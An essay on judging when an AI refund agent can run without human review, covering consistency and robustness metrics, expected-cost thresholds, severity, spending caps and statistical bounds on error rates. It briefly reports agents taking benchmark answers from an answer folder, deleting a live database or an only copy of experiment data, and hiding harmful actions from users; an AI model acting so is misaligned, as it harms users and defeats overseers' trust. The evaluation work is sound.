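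The steady agent scores 1 on outcome consistency, and the erratic agent scores about 0.64 with many runs. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the metric measures only whether results repeat. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page that follows the same measurements, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. For a decision about automation, pass^k is easier to use because an agent must succeed consistently to score well.

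Older figures for outcome consistency may understate how consistent agents were, because the preprint's formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The published paper and the tracker use the corrected formula.

The tracker covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not yet GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

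Part of that narrow range probably comes from the scoring. Robustness compares each agent with its own normal accuracy, so a weak agent's accuracy can't fall far, and the least accurate agent gets a perfect score for robustness to tool faults. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and that third has little room to improve because many agents are already near the maximum, so the separate metrics are more useful to an engineer than the total.

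### Reworded requests and faulty tools

To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task that kept its meaning. To test the effect of faults, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, through errors in the connection, the login or the tool call. They also changed details of the environment that should not matter, such as the names of tool parameters and the format of dates.

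The agents handle broken tools better than new wording. On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for tool faults, but only two reach that level for rewording, where the lowest score is 0.76. This gap is a problem for a customer-service agent because customers often phrase the same request differently. A customer who asks to "send this back" should get the same decision as one who asks to "return my order".

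Small changes to the screen can also make a model less reliable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered only cosmetic features of the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and could have been due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's result hardly changed.

The shop can run the same tests on its frozen packets. An engineer rewrites the customer's message in several ways, and a clerk confirms that the facts and the correct decision have not changed. The engineer then makes the order lookup time out or return an empty list. This may change the correct decision, because an agent that cannot see the order should try again and, if the lookup still fails, refer the request to a person. If the shop counted only completed refunds as correct, as a simple accuracy ratio would, it would wrongly score that referral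 as a failure.

A ratio of averages can also miss new failures caused by rewording. If rewording makes the agent fail 20 packets it used to get right and succeed on 20 it used to get wrong, its accuracy is unchanged and the ratio is still 1. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare the same tasks before and after a change. They count the tasks that became consistently solved (b) and those that stopped being consistently solved (c), then use McNemar's test, with the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c), to check whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. The shop should also look at b and c separately, since many changes in both directions are a sign that wording affects the decisions.

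### Does the route matter if the decision is right?

Two runs can reach the same correct refund by different steps. For example, one might read the policy before the order, while the other reads the order first. Thinkingbox grades only the result. Rabanser and colleagues count differences in the steps against the agent because, they argue, varying sequences are harder to audit and can fail in different ways. They accept that engineers may leave this metric out where varied approaches are welcome.

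The tracker's data suggest that an agent can take quite different routes and still reach consistent outcomes. The most accurate agent has the second-highest score for consistency of outcomes (0.85) and the second-lowest for consistency in the order of its actions (0.63). According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the action metrics compare only successful runs, so the low score reflects different routes to success. All 15 agents are more consistent in which kinds of action they take than in the order they take them.

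For a refund, most of this variation seems harmless, except where the rules require steps in a certain order. The agent must verify the customer's identity before it reveals the order history, and check for an earlier refund before it pays. An agent that pays first and checks afterwards will often leave the database in the correct state, so a test of the database alone will pass it. An agent that never checks will also get the right result whenever there was no earlier refund. The shop can catch both errors by testing that each required step happens in the right order, or block them by building the check into the payment tool. A score for how similar the sequences are overall is a poor substitute, because it treats a missing identity check much like a harmless extra lookup.

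### What benchmarks miss about a firm's own task

Performance on one kind of business task is a weak guide to performance on another. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 82% of Thinkingbox's retail attempts, the best result of any model, but on only 41% of attempts in a bank's internal IT support. Retail was the easiest area on average and car insurance the hardest. The retail score is itself an average over deliveries, returns, warranties and memberships. Li, Ko and colleagues chose the proportions, and they do not claim that their tasks represent real business requests.

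Their simulated user is also easier to deal with than many customers, because it cooperates, keeps to one goal, and is told never to invent facts. The shop's customers misremember dates, change their minds and sometimes lie to get money. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks from their tests. An agent could score well on both and still approve fraudulent claims.

Benchmark designers need tasks with one clear answer, so Li, Ko and colleagues removed ambiguous ones, though a live agent still receives them. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the benchmark doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an agent that issues the right refund but states the wrong amount would pass.

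Mistakes in a benchmark can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. When the Princeton team audited its own GAIA setup, it found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers and in many cases went directly to copies of the benchmark online. An agent that succeeds repeatedly under these conditions may have found the same answer key each time. The team has since blocked these routes.

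Public results can help the shop choose which models to try and how to design a test, but the shop has to measure the error rate on its own requests. It can run each packet ten times and sort the packets by whether the agent always, sometimes or never gets them right. If the packets it always gets right cluster in one task class, such as unopened goods returned on time, that class is a candidate for unsupervised automation. If the packets it sometimes gets right are spread across every class, the agent resembles the erratic agent, and narrowing its job will not make the remaining decisions dependable.

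## What error rate is too high?

Whether the shop can accept a 3% error rate depends on the costs of a wrong decision and of the alternatives. Clerks take time and make mistakes too. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between people and automation by expected value, which weights the cost of each outcome by its probability. The shop can use the same method for the refund agent.

### The cost of one decision

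The calculation for the invented shop needs seven figures.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Cost of a clerk deciding a request alone | $4.00 |
| p | The clerk's error rate | 1% |
| a | Cost of running the agent on a request | $0.10 |
| e | The agent's error rate | 3% |
| r | Cost of a clerk reviewing the agent's proposal | $1.50 |
| d | Share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches | 70% |
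| L | Average loss from a wrong decision | $200 |

The expected cost per request is then:

Person alone: h + pL = 4.00 + 0.01 × 200 = $6.00

Unsupervised agent: a + eL = 0.10 + 0.03 × 200 = $6.10

Supervised agent: a + r + (1 − d)eL = 0.10 + 1.50 + 0.30 × 0.03 × 200 = $3.40

At 10,000 requests a month, clerks alone cost $60,000, the unsupervised agent costs $61,000 and the supervised agent costs $34,000. The agent itself costs almost nothing to run, so nearly all of the unsupervised agent's $6.10 per request comes from its mistakes.

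Review adds r to the cost of each request and prevents losses of deL on average. The shop should therefore drop the review only if deL is less than r:

e < r / (dL) = 1.50 / (0.70 × 200) ≈ 1.07%

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads bank statements and invoices. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has a simpler version, which assumes that the person who takes over a case is always right. With the shop's review cost, this version would set the limit at 0.75%.

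Supervision also stops being cheaper than a clerk working alone once the agent's error rate reaches about 7.3%. Before any repairs to its environment, the agent gets 12% of live requests wrong. At that rate, supervision would cost $8.80 and the shop should give the work back to clerks, assuming they still err on only 1% of requests when they have the same late courier data.

The threshold also holds only if reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturned just 0.5% of correct decisions, supervision would cost $4.37 and the threshold would rise to about 1.8%.

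### What moves the threshold

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the agent's error rate at 3%.

| Assumption | Threshold for dropping review | Person alone | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.07% | $6.00 | $6.10 | $3.40 |
| A wrong decision costs $50 | 4.29% | $4.50 | $1.60 | $2.05 |
| A wrong decision costs $1,000 | 0.21% | $14.00 | $30.10 | $10.60 |
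| The reviewer catches 35% of errors | 2.14% | $6.00 | $6.10 | $5.50 |
| The reviewer catches 95% of errors | 0.79% | $6.00 | $6.10 | $1.90 |
| The shop reverses 80% of mistakes, at $10 each | 4.46% | $4.48 | $1.54 | $2.03 |

A threshold can rise because reviewers miss more errors. If they caught only 22% of errors, the threshold would be 3.4%, and the unsupervised agent would cost less than the supervised one ($6.10 versus $6.28), even though the agent itself had not improved. Clerks working alone would cost the least, at $6.00, so it is a mistake to compare only the two ways of using the agent.

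Real catch rates vary widely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. Software reviewers can do worse. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that judged conversations from a live food-ordering agent caught two of the nine patterns of error that people had found in one batch. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports higher rates. A checker with fixed rules caught 71% of inserted faults, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were independent, they would catch about 96% together, so the rules and the judges seem to miss largely different errors. But inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the shop would have to measure d on its own requests.

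People who compare a model's running cost with a salary tend to underestimate the cost of review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, put the average cost of having a professional do a task at $361 and the average cost of reviewing a model's version at $86. On running costs alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional. Once an expert had reviewed each deliverable and redone the unsatisfactory ones, it was only 1.18 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, the same procedure cost more than having the professional do the work. These models are now old, but the calculation still shows why a very low price per request is a poor guide to whether to automate.

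A better model may not reduce the number of mistakes that get through review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search that a worker stops when looking further is no longer worth the time. As errors become rarer, the worker spends less time looking, and the same number get through. Quality improves only when errors are so rare that checking isn't worthwhile at all. The result is theoretical, but it gives the shop a reason to measure d again whenever it changes models, separate from the attention reviewers lose by approving proposals all day.

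### Rare and ruinous errors

The $200 is an average over mistakes that may differ greatly. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, defined as tasks on which graders had preferred a professional's work. The experts most often rated the model's version acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that included insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 won on 39% of tasks, catastrophic failures made up less than 2% of all its work.

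Such a small share can still account for most of the cost. Suppose 97% of the shop's wrong refunds cost $100 each and the other 3% cost about $3,430. The average is $200, and just over half of it comes from the rare cases. An engineer who examined 30 wrong refunds would have a 40% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. In that case, the engineer would set L at $100 and the threshold at 2.1%, twice what it should be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, mostly harmless failures with a few catastrophic ones, as common among agents.

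Severity can also change with conditions. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) tested several agents in 2,000 runs with simulated everyday faults, such as a missing web page. In 64.85% of the runs, the agent did something of medium or high severity that affected security, privacy, safety, honesty or authorisation. An agent may therefore keep completing tasks when its tools break, but make more severe errors. The shop should estimate L from mistakes made when tools fail as well as when they work.

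Some losses are too large to judge by expected cost. A one-in-ten-million chance per request of losing $5 million adds only 50 cents to the expected cost per request. But the shop handles 120,000 requests a year, so it would have about a 1.2% chance each year of suffering that loss. If losing $5 million would close the business, there would be no later savings to offset it. No affordable test could show that the chance was one in ten million rather than one in a million.

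### Reversing a mistake

Let v be the chance that someone reverses a mistake before it does its full damage, and u the cost of reversing it. The average loss becomes (1 − v)L + vu. With v at 80% and u at $10, it falls from $200 to $48 (the last row of the table above). Letting staff cancel a pending refund for a day is one way to raise v.

But somebody has to notice the mistake during that day. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents doing software engineering, computer work and science. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct. In the *Agent Meltdowns* runs with harmful behaviour, half the agents did not report it to the user. If nobody examines the pending refunds, v is close to zero however long the delay.

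Rahman and colleagues also audited the runs for unsafe actions and found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. Some occurred in runs the benchmark had scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A cost model that counts only failed tasks would leave out that loss.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, a category that included emails to customers. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the system, and almost half the calls came from software engineering. The share would be higher for a refund agent, since most of its successful runs end in a payment or a message. But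 if only a small part of an agent's work is irreversible, a person can approve that part without checking everything else.

### Who bears the loss

The price of a mistake depends on whose losses count. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines the price of error as the most that the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid one mistake. By that definition, a customer's loss counts only as far as the organisation cares about it.

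Suppose a wrongly refused refund costs the shop $30 in lost goodwill and the customer $170. If the shop counts only its own $30, the threshold is about 7.1%, so it will let an agent with a 3% error rate run unsupervised. If it counts the full $200, it will keep the reviewer. In the first case, the shop saves the cost of review, while customers bear their losses from wrong refusals without having agreed to the arrangement.

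The total of everyone's losses can hide an unfair distribution. If the agent mostly errs on messages from people writing in a second language, faster answers for other customers don't compensate those people. The shop needs the error rate for such groups as well as for the whole task class. With a maximum rate for each group, the shop would not accept a high rate for one group just because the rates for others were low.

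### One fault repeated thousands of times

An agent applies the same model and instructions to every request, so a single fault can affect all the requests that share some feature, whereas clerks make different mistakes on different days.

If the agent's errors are independent, a 3% rate produces about 300 wrong decisions a month, and the total will usually stay between 265 and 335. If the agent instead makes no errors in most months, but each month has a 10% chance of a fault that causes 3,000 wrong decisions, perhaps because a supplier has changed a date format, the average is still 300 a month and the expected cost is still $6.10 per request. But all the errors then fall in the few bad months, and the shop loses $600,000 in each.

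A second model added as a reviewer will probably miss some of the first model's errors, even if it performs well on a general test, because the two may share the same faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites tests on 224 programming problems, in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes.

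The problem can extend beyond one company. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that even when a scoring rule looks best to each organisation, society can be worse off if they all adopt it than if they use independent, less accurate judges. If one shop's clerk treats a customer unfairly, the customer can try another shop, but that helps less if every shop uses the same model.

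Errors also spread within a single run. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a cost model, which it presents as a conceptual sketch rather than an estimate. If errors don't spread and every action has the same expected harm, the cheapest policy is to review either every action or none. If errors do spread, some review can be worthwhile even when checking an action costs more than the expected harm from that action alone. The steps within a refund request affect one another, but requests from different customers seldom do.

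### The case for absolute limits

An absolute limit rules out some actions or error rates even when the average is good enough to meet an expected-cost threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a set of gates, each with a maximum rate for one critical error, such as reading an outgoing payment as an incoming one. A system that fails any gate can't run automatically, even if its overall score is higher than that of a system that passes them all. Safety-critical industries also set such maximums. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

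The argument for limits is strongest for rare, severe and repeated losses, where the cost model is weakest because the shop can't estimate them well. A limit that software enforces also keeps working when the model ignores its instructions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The catalogue has 92 failures that no attacker provoked, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that it can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

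One objection is that people make mistakes too, and employers seldom hold them to such standards. The shop's clerks make about 100 wrong decisions a month, and nobody has asked them to prove that they will never cause a disaster. If the agent made fewer severe errors than the clerks, a rule that kept it away from large refunds would hurt customers. Much of the published evidence can't show whether models make fewer severe errors than people, because it measures only the models' failures. Patwardhan and colleagues, for instance, left unsatisfactory human work out of their cost comparison.

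The objection that people make errors too is a good argument against demanding perfection from the agent. A fair test gives clerks and the agent the same packets and compares their severe errors as well as their totals. The objection is less convincing against limits on what the agent may do, because companies already set such limits for people. A junior clerk may be able to approve refunds only up to a certain sum, and a large transfer may need two signatures, whatever the clerk's record. These rules limit the damage from one bad decision, and nobody has to estimate how likely that decision is.

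An agent also needs a daily cap on the total it can pay out, because it can repeat a mistake much faster than a clerk can. If the payment tool stops at the cap, a fault that would have cost $600,000 over a month can cost only the capped amount before someone has to investigate. Requiring approval for large refunds is also cheap. If 2% of the shop's requests are above the approval limit, a reviewer would check 200 a month for $300. The shop could relax the approval limit once the agent had matched the clerks on large refunds, but it would still need the daily cap, since a good record on individual requests doesn't rule out a fault that affects thousands of them at once.

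## How many trials does it take to trust a low error rate?

The invented shop now tries a newer model, which gets 4 of 400 complete refund packets wrong, an error rate of 1%. The clerk's review costs more than it saves if the true error rate is below 1.07%, so the shop might consider dropping it. But an agent with a true rate of 1.07% would make four or fewer errors in 400 packets about 57% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would do so about 10% of the time. Before dropping the review, the shop needs to know which true rates could plausibly have produced four errors.

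### The range around four errors

A confidence interval gives that range. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, explains how to compute the exact version from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors X in a fixed number of independent trials. For the 400 packets, the 95% interval runs from p_L to p_U, where:

P(X ≥ 4) = 2.5% if the true rate is p_L

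P(X ≤ 4) = 2.5% if the true rate is p_U

Solving both equations with software gives an interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The threshold of 1.07% is well inside that interval, so we can't yet tell from the test whether the agent is good enough.

The formula in most introductory courses, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 0.02% to 1.98% here, and the upper end is too low. If the agent had made no errors, the range would have zero width, as though its true error rate were certain to be zero. NIST notes that the formula's lower limit can even be negative, and prefers the Wilson method, which works for nearly all sample sizes. The Wilson upper limit for the 400 packets is also 2.5%.

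The relative precision of an estimated error rate depends on how many errors the engineer has seen. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, calculates that measuring a failure rate to within 20% of its value takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At a 1% error rate, the shop would have to judge about 9,600 requests, almost a month of its traffic, to see that many. But it only needs good evidence that the rate is below the threshold, not a precise figure.

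### What a run without errors proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent requests without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives the length of an error-free run that would put a 95% upper bound at p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Trusting an error rate of 1.07% takes 279 trials. This bound is one-sided, which suits the shop because it only needs to guard against the agent doing worse than expected.

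Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the upper bound after n error-free trials is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples larger than 30.

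The next table applies the exact formula to the shop. It assumes that two clerks judge each packet, at $4 each.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Error-free requests needed | Equivalent traffic | Cost of judging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07% | 279 | Less than a day | $2,232 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9 days | $23,960 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 months | About $240,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3 million | 25 years | About $24 million |

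A model can still pass after making errors, but the test has to be longer. With one error, the shop needs 442 requests to put the bound below 1.07%, and with four it needs about 850. It stopped at 400, less than half of that.

A short test also fails good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, less than half the threshold, has only a 25% chance of handling 279 requests without a mistake. If the shop judges 1,600 requests and allows up to ten errors, the same agent passes about 82% of the time, while an agent at the threshold still passes less than 5% of the time. Failing the short test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is unfit, and an engineer should run the longer test before withdrawing a task because of that failure.

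It is easy to misread the 95%. It means that if the true rate were 1.07%, about 95% of samples of 279 would contain at least one error. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to start from that earlier belief and update it. For an observer who begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive:

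Chance of no failure in the next t hours, after t₀ hours without one = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. If we count requests instead of hours, 279 successes give even odds that the next 279 requests will also succeed, and less than a 3% chance that a month of 10,000 requests will pass without an error.

An upper bound on the error rate is a good test for an agent to pass, but a poor estimate to use in a cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as an estimate in order to be conservative may have the opposite effect. If the agent has handled only 35 test requests, all correctly, the upper bound is 8.2%. At that rate, supervising the agent would cost more than giving the work to clerks, so the shop would abandon an agent that had made no mistakes. If the engineer instead assumes before testing that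 every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected rate after 35 successes is 2.7%, and supervising the agent is much cheaper than using clerks.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

Few teams wait until a test ends to check the results, and stopping at the first good result raises an agent's chance of passing by luck. Say the shop recalculates the 95% bound after every request and stops as soon as it falls below 1.07%. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1.07% has a 5% chance of passing at request 279. If it doesn't pass then, it gets another chance at request 442, then at 587 and 723. By then, its total chance of having passed is almost 11%, and that chance keeps rising as long as the shop keeps checking. Testing several models also makes a lucky pass more likely. If five models with that same error rate each take the 279-request test on separate packets, there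 is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

A sequential test allows for constant looking from the start. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed collecting cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose, with the investigator fixing the risk of each wrong choice in advance. The shop might name 0.5% as a good error rate (p₀) and 1.07% as a bad one (p₁), and accept a 20% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one. After n requests with k errors, it calculates how much more likely the results are under the bad rate than under the good one:

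Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

Each error multiplies Λ by 2.14, and each correct decision reduces it by about 0.6%. The shop accepts the agent once Λ falls to 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625, rejects it once Λ reaches 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and otherwise judges another request. It accepts after 483 requests without an error, and each error postpones acceptance by about 133 requests. Three errors in the first 129 requests lead to rejection. Four errors in 400 requests give a Λ of about 2.2, so the shop would continue testing unless the errors had come early enough to lead to rejection.

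By Wald's approximations, this test needs about 1,000 requests on average for an agent with a 0.5% error rate and 550 for one at 1.07%. The real averages are somewhat higher, because a single error can push Λ well past the limit, but still below the 1,600 requests of the fixed test with similar risks. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equally low risks needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is one of the two rates the test compares. A particular run can still take longer than the fixed test. The observed error rate when the test stops is also a biased estimate, since the test tends to stop on a lucky or unlucky streak, so an engineer who also wants to know the true rate should keep measuring.

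### Related cases and unrepresentative samples

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 400 trials were 40 packets run ten times each. Repeating a packet doesn't add any customers. If n is the number of runs, m the number of runs per packet and ρ the correlation between runs of the same packet, the trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 that is 73, and if the agent always treats a packet the same way, it is 40. An error-free test would then support an upper bound of about 7%, where someone who counted 400 trials would have claimed 0.75%. Requests can also be related because they come from the same sale, the same courier or the same fraudster. It does no harm that some requests are harder than others, as long as the shop draws them at random.

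The calculations also assume that the error rate stays the same over time. Butler and Finelli (1993) note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the rate varies, the tester has to estimate it at each point in time, which takes still more data. A test within a single month has a 90% chance of missing the fault that occurs in one month out of ten and causes thousands of wrong refunds, however many requests the shop judges. Each month is only one trial for faults like this, so the shop would need 29 months without one to show that they occur in fewer than a tenth of months.

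A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and a biased sample can distort the estimate more. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and say that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. If the shop's test missed a type of request that makes up 5% of live traffic, and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong, those errors would account for one percentage point of the live error rate. The test that found 4 errors in 400 also used only complete packets, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails when the courier feed is late. The shop needs a separate sample of live requests, including those with missing information, before it removes the review.

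### Wrong answers in the key

The shop's clerks get about 1% of requests wrong. If the shop had used one clerk's decisions as the answer key for the 400 packets, the key would have contained about four wrong answers, and an agent that made no mistakes would have been marked wrong on each of them. At such low error rates, mistakes in the key can affect the agent's score as much as its own mistakes do.

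Having a second clerk judge each packet removes most of these mistakes. A third person can then examine every case where the agent and the key disagree, which takes little time because there are so few. But if a vague policy leads the agent and both clerks to the same wrong answer, there will be no disagreement to examine, so the shop should also have a senior colleague recheck a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed.

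A language model that grades the decisions is cheaper, but its own errors distort the result. If it catches a share s of real errors and wrongly flags a share f of correct decisions, an agent with true error rate e will appear to have the rate:

s × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose s is 70% and f is 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% then appears to have a rate of 1.3% and fails the test. About three-quarters of the apparent errors are false alarms. A person can clear those by rechecking every flagged decision, but that won't find the errors the grader missed. Because the grader misses 30% of errors, the shop needs 399 requests without a confirmed error, instead of 279, to get below the threshold. The shop can only learn s and f by having people judge a sample of the same decisions, including many that the grader passed.

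Butler and Finelli observed that judging whether each answer is right often takes much longer than running the program. This is true of the refund agent, where a run costs ten cents and judging the result costs eight dollars.

### Changes after the test

If the shop rewrites the instructions to handle the four cases that produced errors and runs the same 400 packets again, it may well get no errors. That result doesn't support an upper bound of 0.75%, because the shop wrote the new instructions to fix errors in those packets. It needs to test them on new packets.

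Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair to safety-critical software can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by it. The problem seems at least as serious for a language model, since changing a sentence in the prompt can affect requests unrelated to the original mistake.

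Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold over the same period, from 289 to 1,054 units.

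The shop can retest a new model version on the saved packets, provided nobody has tuned the agent on them. How much the old version's results still count depends on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists even for ordinary software. A cautious engineer would ignore the old results when calculating a bound on the new version's error rate, and use them only to spot packets that the new version has started to get wrong.

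### Failure rates too low to test

For a target such as one failure in a million requests, the shop would need 25 years of error-free traffic. Engineers in aviation and transport faced this problem decades ago.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement didn't help. In one program, successive repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

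Their argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that a system receiving one input a day would take 1.3 years to test to the same standard. A refund agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, and its reliability targets are far lower. But the calculation doesn't include the time needed to judge the answers.

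Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are so much more common that a few million miles could be enough. By the same reasoning, the shop can measure how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes, but ruinous ones are too rare to measure in the number of trials it can run.

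Other evidence can add to testing, though less than people hope. A supplier may say that its agents have succeeded at every previous customer. If we treat each customer as an independent trial and start with no other knowledge of the success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds after n successes out of n at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five. Combining a good record with a long error-free test gives more confidence, but they don't expect a dramatic gain. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must, in effect, have believed the million-hour figure before testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but also notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

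None of this shows that a system is unreliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, and the evidence came from many switches in service.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

An ordinary test records only whether each decision was right. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating the probability that the query will produce a bad behaviour. A model might handle a request correctly once and still have a 2% chance of getting it wrong the next time. Small chances add up over many requests. If each of 10,000 requests has a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering a disastrous reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one such reply.

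The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of its rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score represents a one-in-1,000 query. Extending the line gives a forecast for an untested one-in-100,000 query.

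Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts by generating 100,000 attempts to extract instructions for each of several dangerous substances. When they used 900 attempts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72%. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

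A tenfold margin of error is wide for a shop choosing between 1% and 0.1%. The forecasts also come without error bars, depend on only ten data points and assume that future queries resemble the test queries. The models were 2024 versions of Claude, and the largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. If a new courier code that is absent from the test set causes wrong refunds, extrapolating from the test results won't reveal the problem. A reassuring forecast is therefore not enough to justify removing human review, though a bad one is a good reason to keep it.

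The method also needs many samples to measure a small probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, so that bad replies become common, and then correct for the steering by weighting each reply based on how likely the original model was to produce it. Engineers who rent a model may not have the access this requires. They can still run every packet a few times, stop early on those that look safe, and use the remaining runs on the few that have already gone wrong once.

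## Can the model tell which cases to hand over?

The invented refund agent can decline to decide a request and pass it to a clerk, which researchers call abstention. An agent that often makes mistakes may still be worth keeping if it abstains on most of the requests it would get wrong. Suppose the agent with the 3% error rate refers 20% of requests and errs on 0.6% of those it keeps. The shop pays $0.10 to run the agent on each request, $6.00 for each one a clerk decides (including the clerk's own mistakes) and $200 for each mistake the agent still makes:

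0.10 + 0.20 × 6.00 + 0.80 × 0.006 × 200 = $2.26

The same agent costs $6.10 per request if it never refers anything, and $3.40 if a clerk reviews every proposal.

### What a good referral saves

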